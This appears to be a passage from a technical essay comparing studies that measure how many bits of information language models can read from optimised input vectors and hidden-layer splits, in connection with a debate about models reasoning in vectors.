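The two results for optimised input vectors are directly comparable, since they use the same model and formula and differ mainly in how strict their criteria for success are. De Andrade and colleagues' figures for different layers are nearly comparable, but the deeper splits also had higher perplexity. At equal perplexity, the gap between the third and ninth layers would probably be wider.

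It is risky to compare the 16,384 bits of a 4-bit vector with the 4,391 bits recovered from an input vector. The 16,384 bits are enough to keep a model working on ordinary text, and they allow for every possible combination of rounded values. The 4,391 bits are a lower bound on what the model can read from a vector designed for it. The amount recovered from a designed vector could exceed 16,384 bits without contradiction if the model can use finer differences in that vector than it needs in an ordinary one.

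We can't conclude from Llama's 4,391 bits and GPT-2's 249 that the larger model's vectors hold 18 times as much, because the vectors differ in width and the two studies used different methods. Tarasov and colleagues put a whole text into one vector, whereas de Andrade and colleagues sent a new vector for each token and could use the summaries of earlier ones to predict it. The figures in the last two rows of the table aren't measures of bits per vector, but both are useful for comparing networks measured in the same way.

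The experiments with optimised inputs are the most relevant to the debate about reasoning in vectors. They show that a model can read thousands of bits from a single vector, far more than from a token. But the model needed about 1,400 forward passes to output them, at roughly 3 bits per pass. That rate isn't a firm limit, because models in Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), which Tarasov and colleagues cite, produced hundreds of correct tokens in one pass from two such vectors. Producing the vector is harder than reading it. Each one took a long search using the finished text, while a model reasoning in vectors would have to produce a usable one in every forward pass. The two sides disagree about how many bits would survive after a hundred passes if a model's own vectors were fed back into it, and none of these studies measured that.
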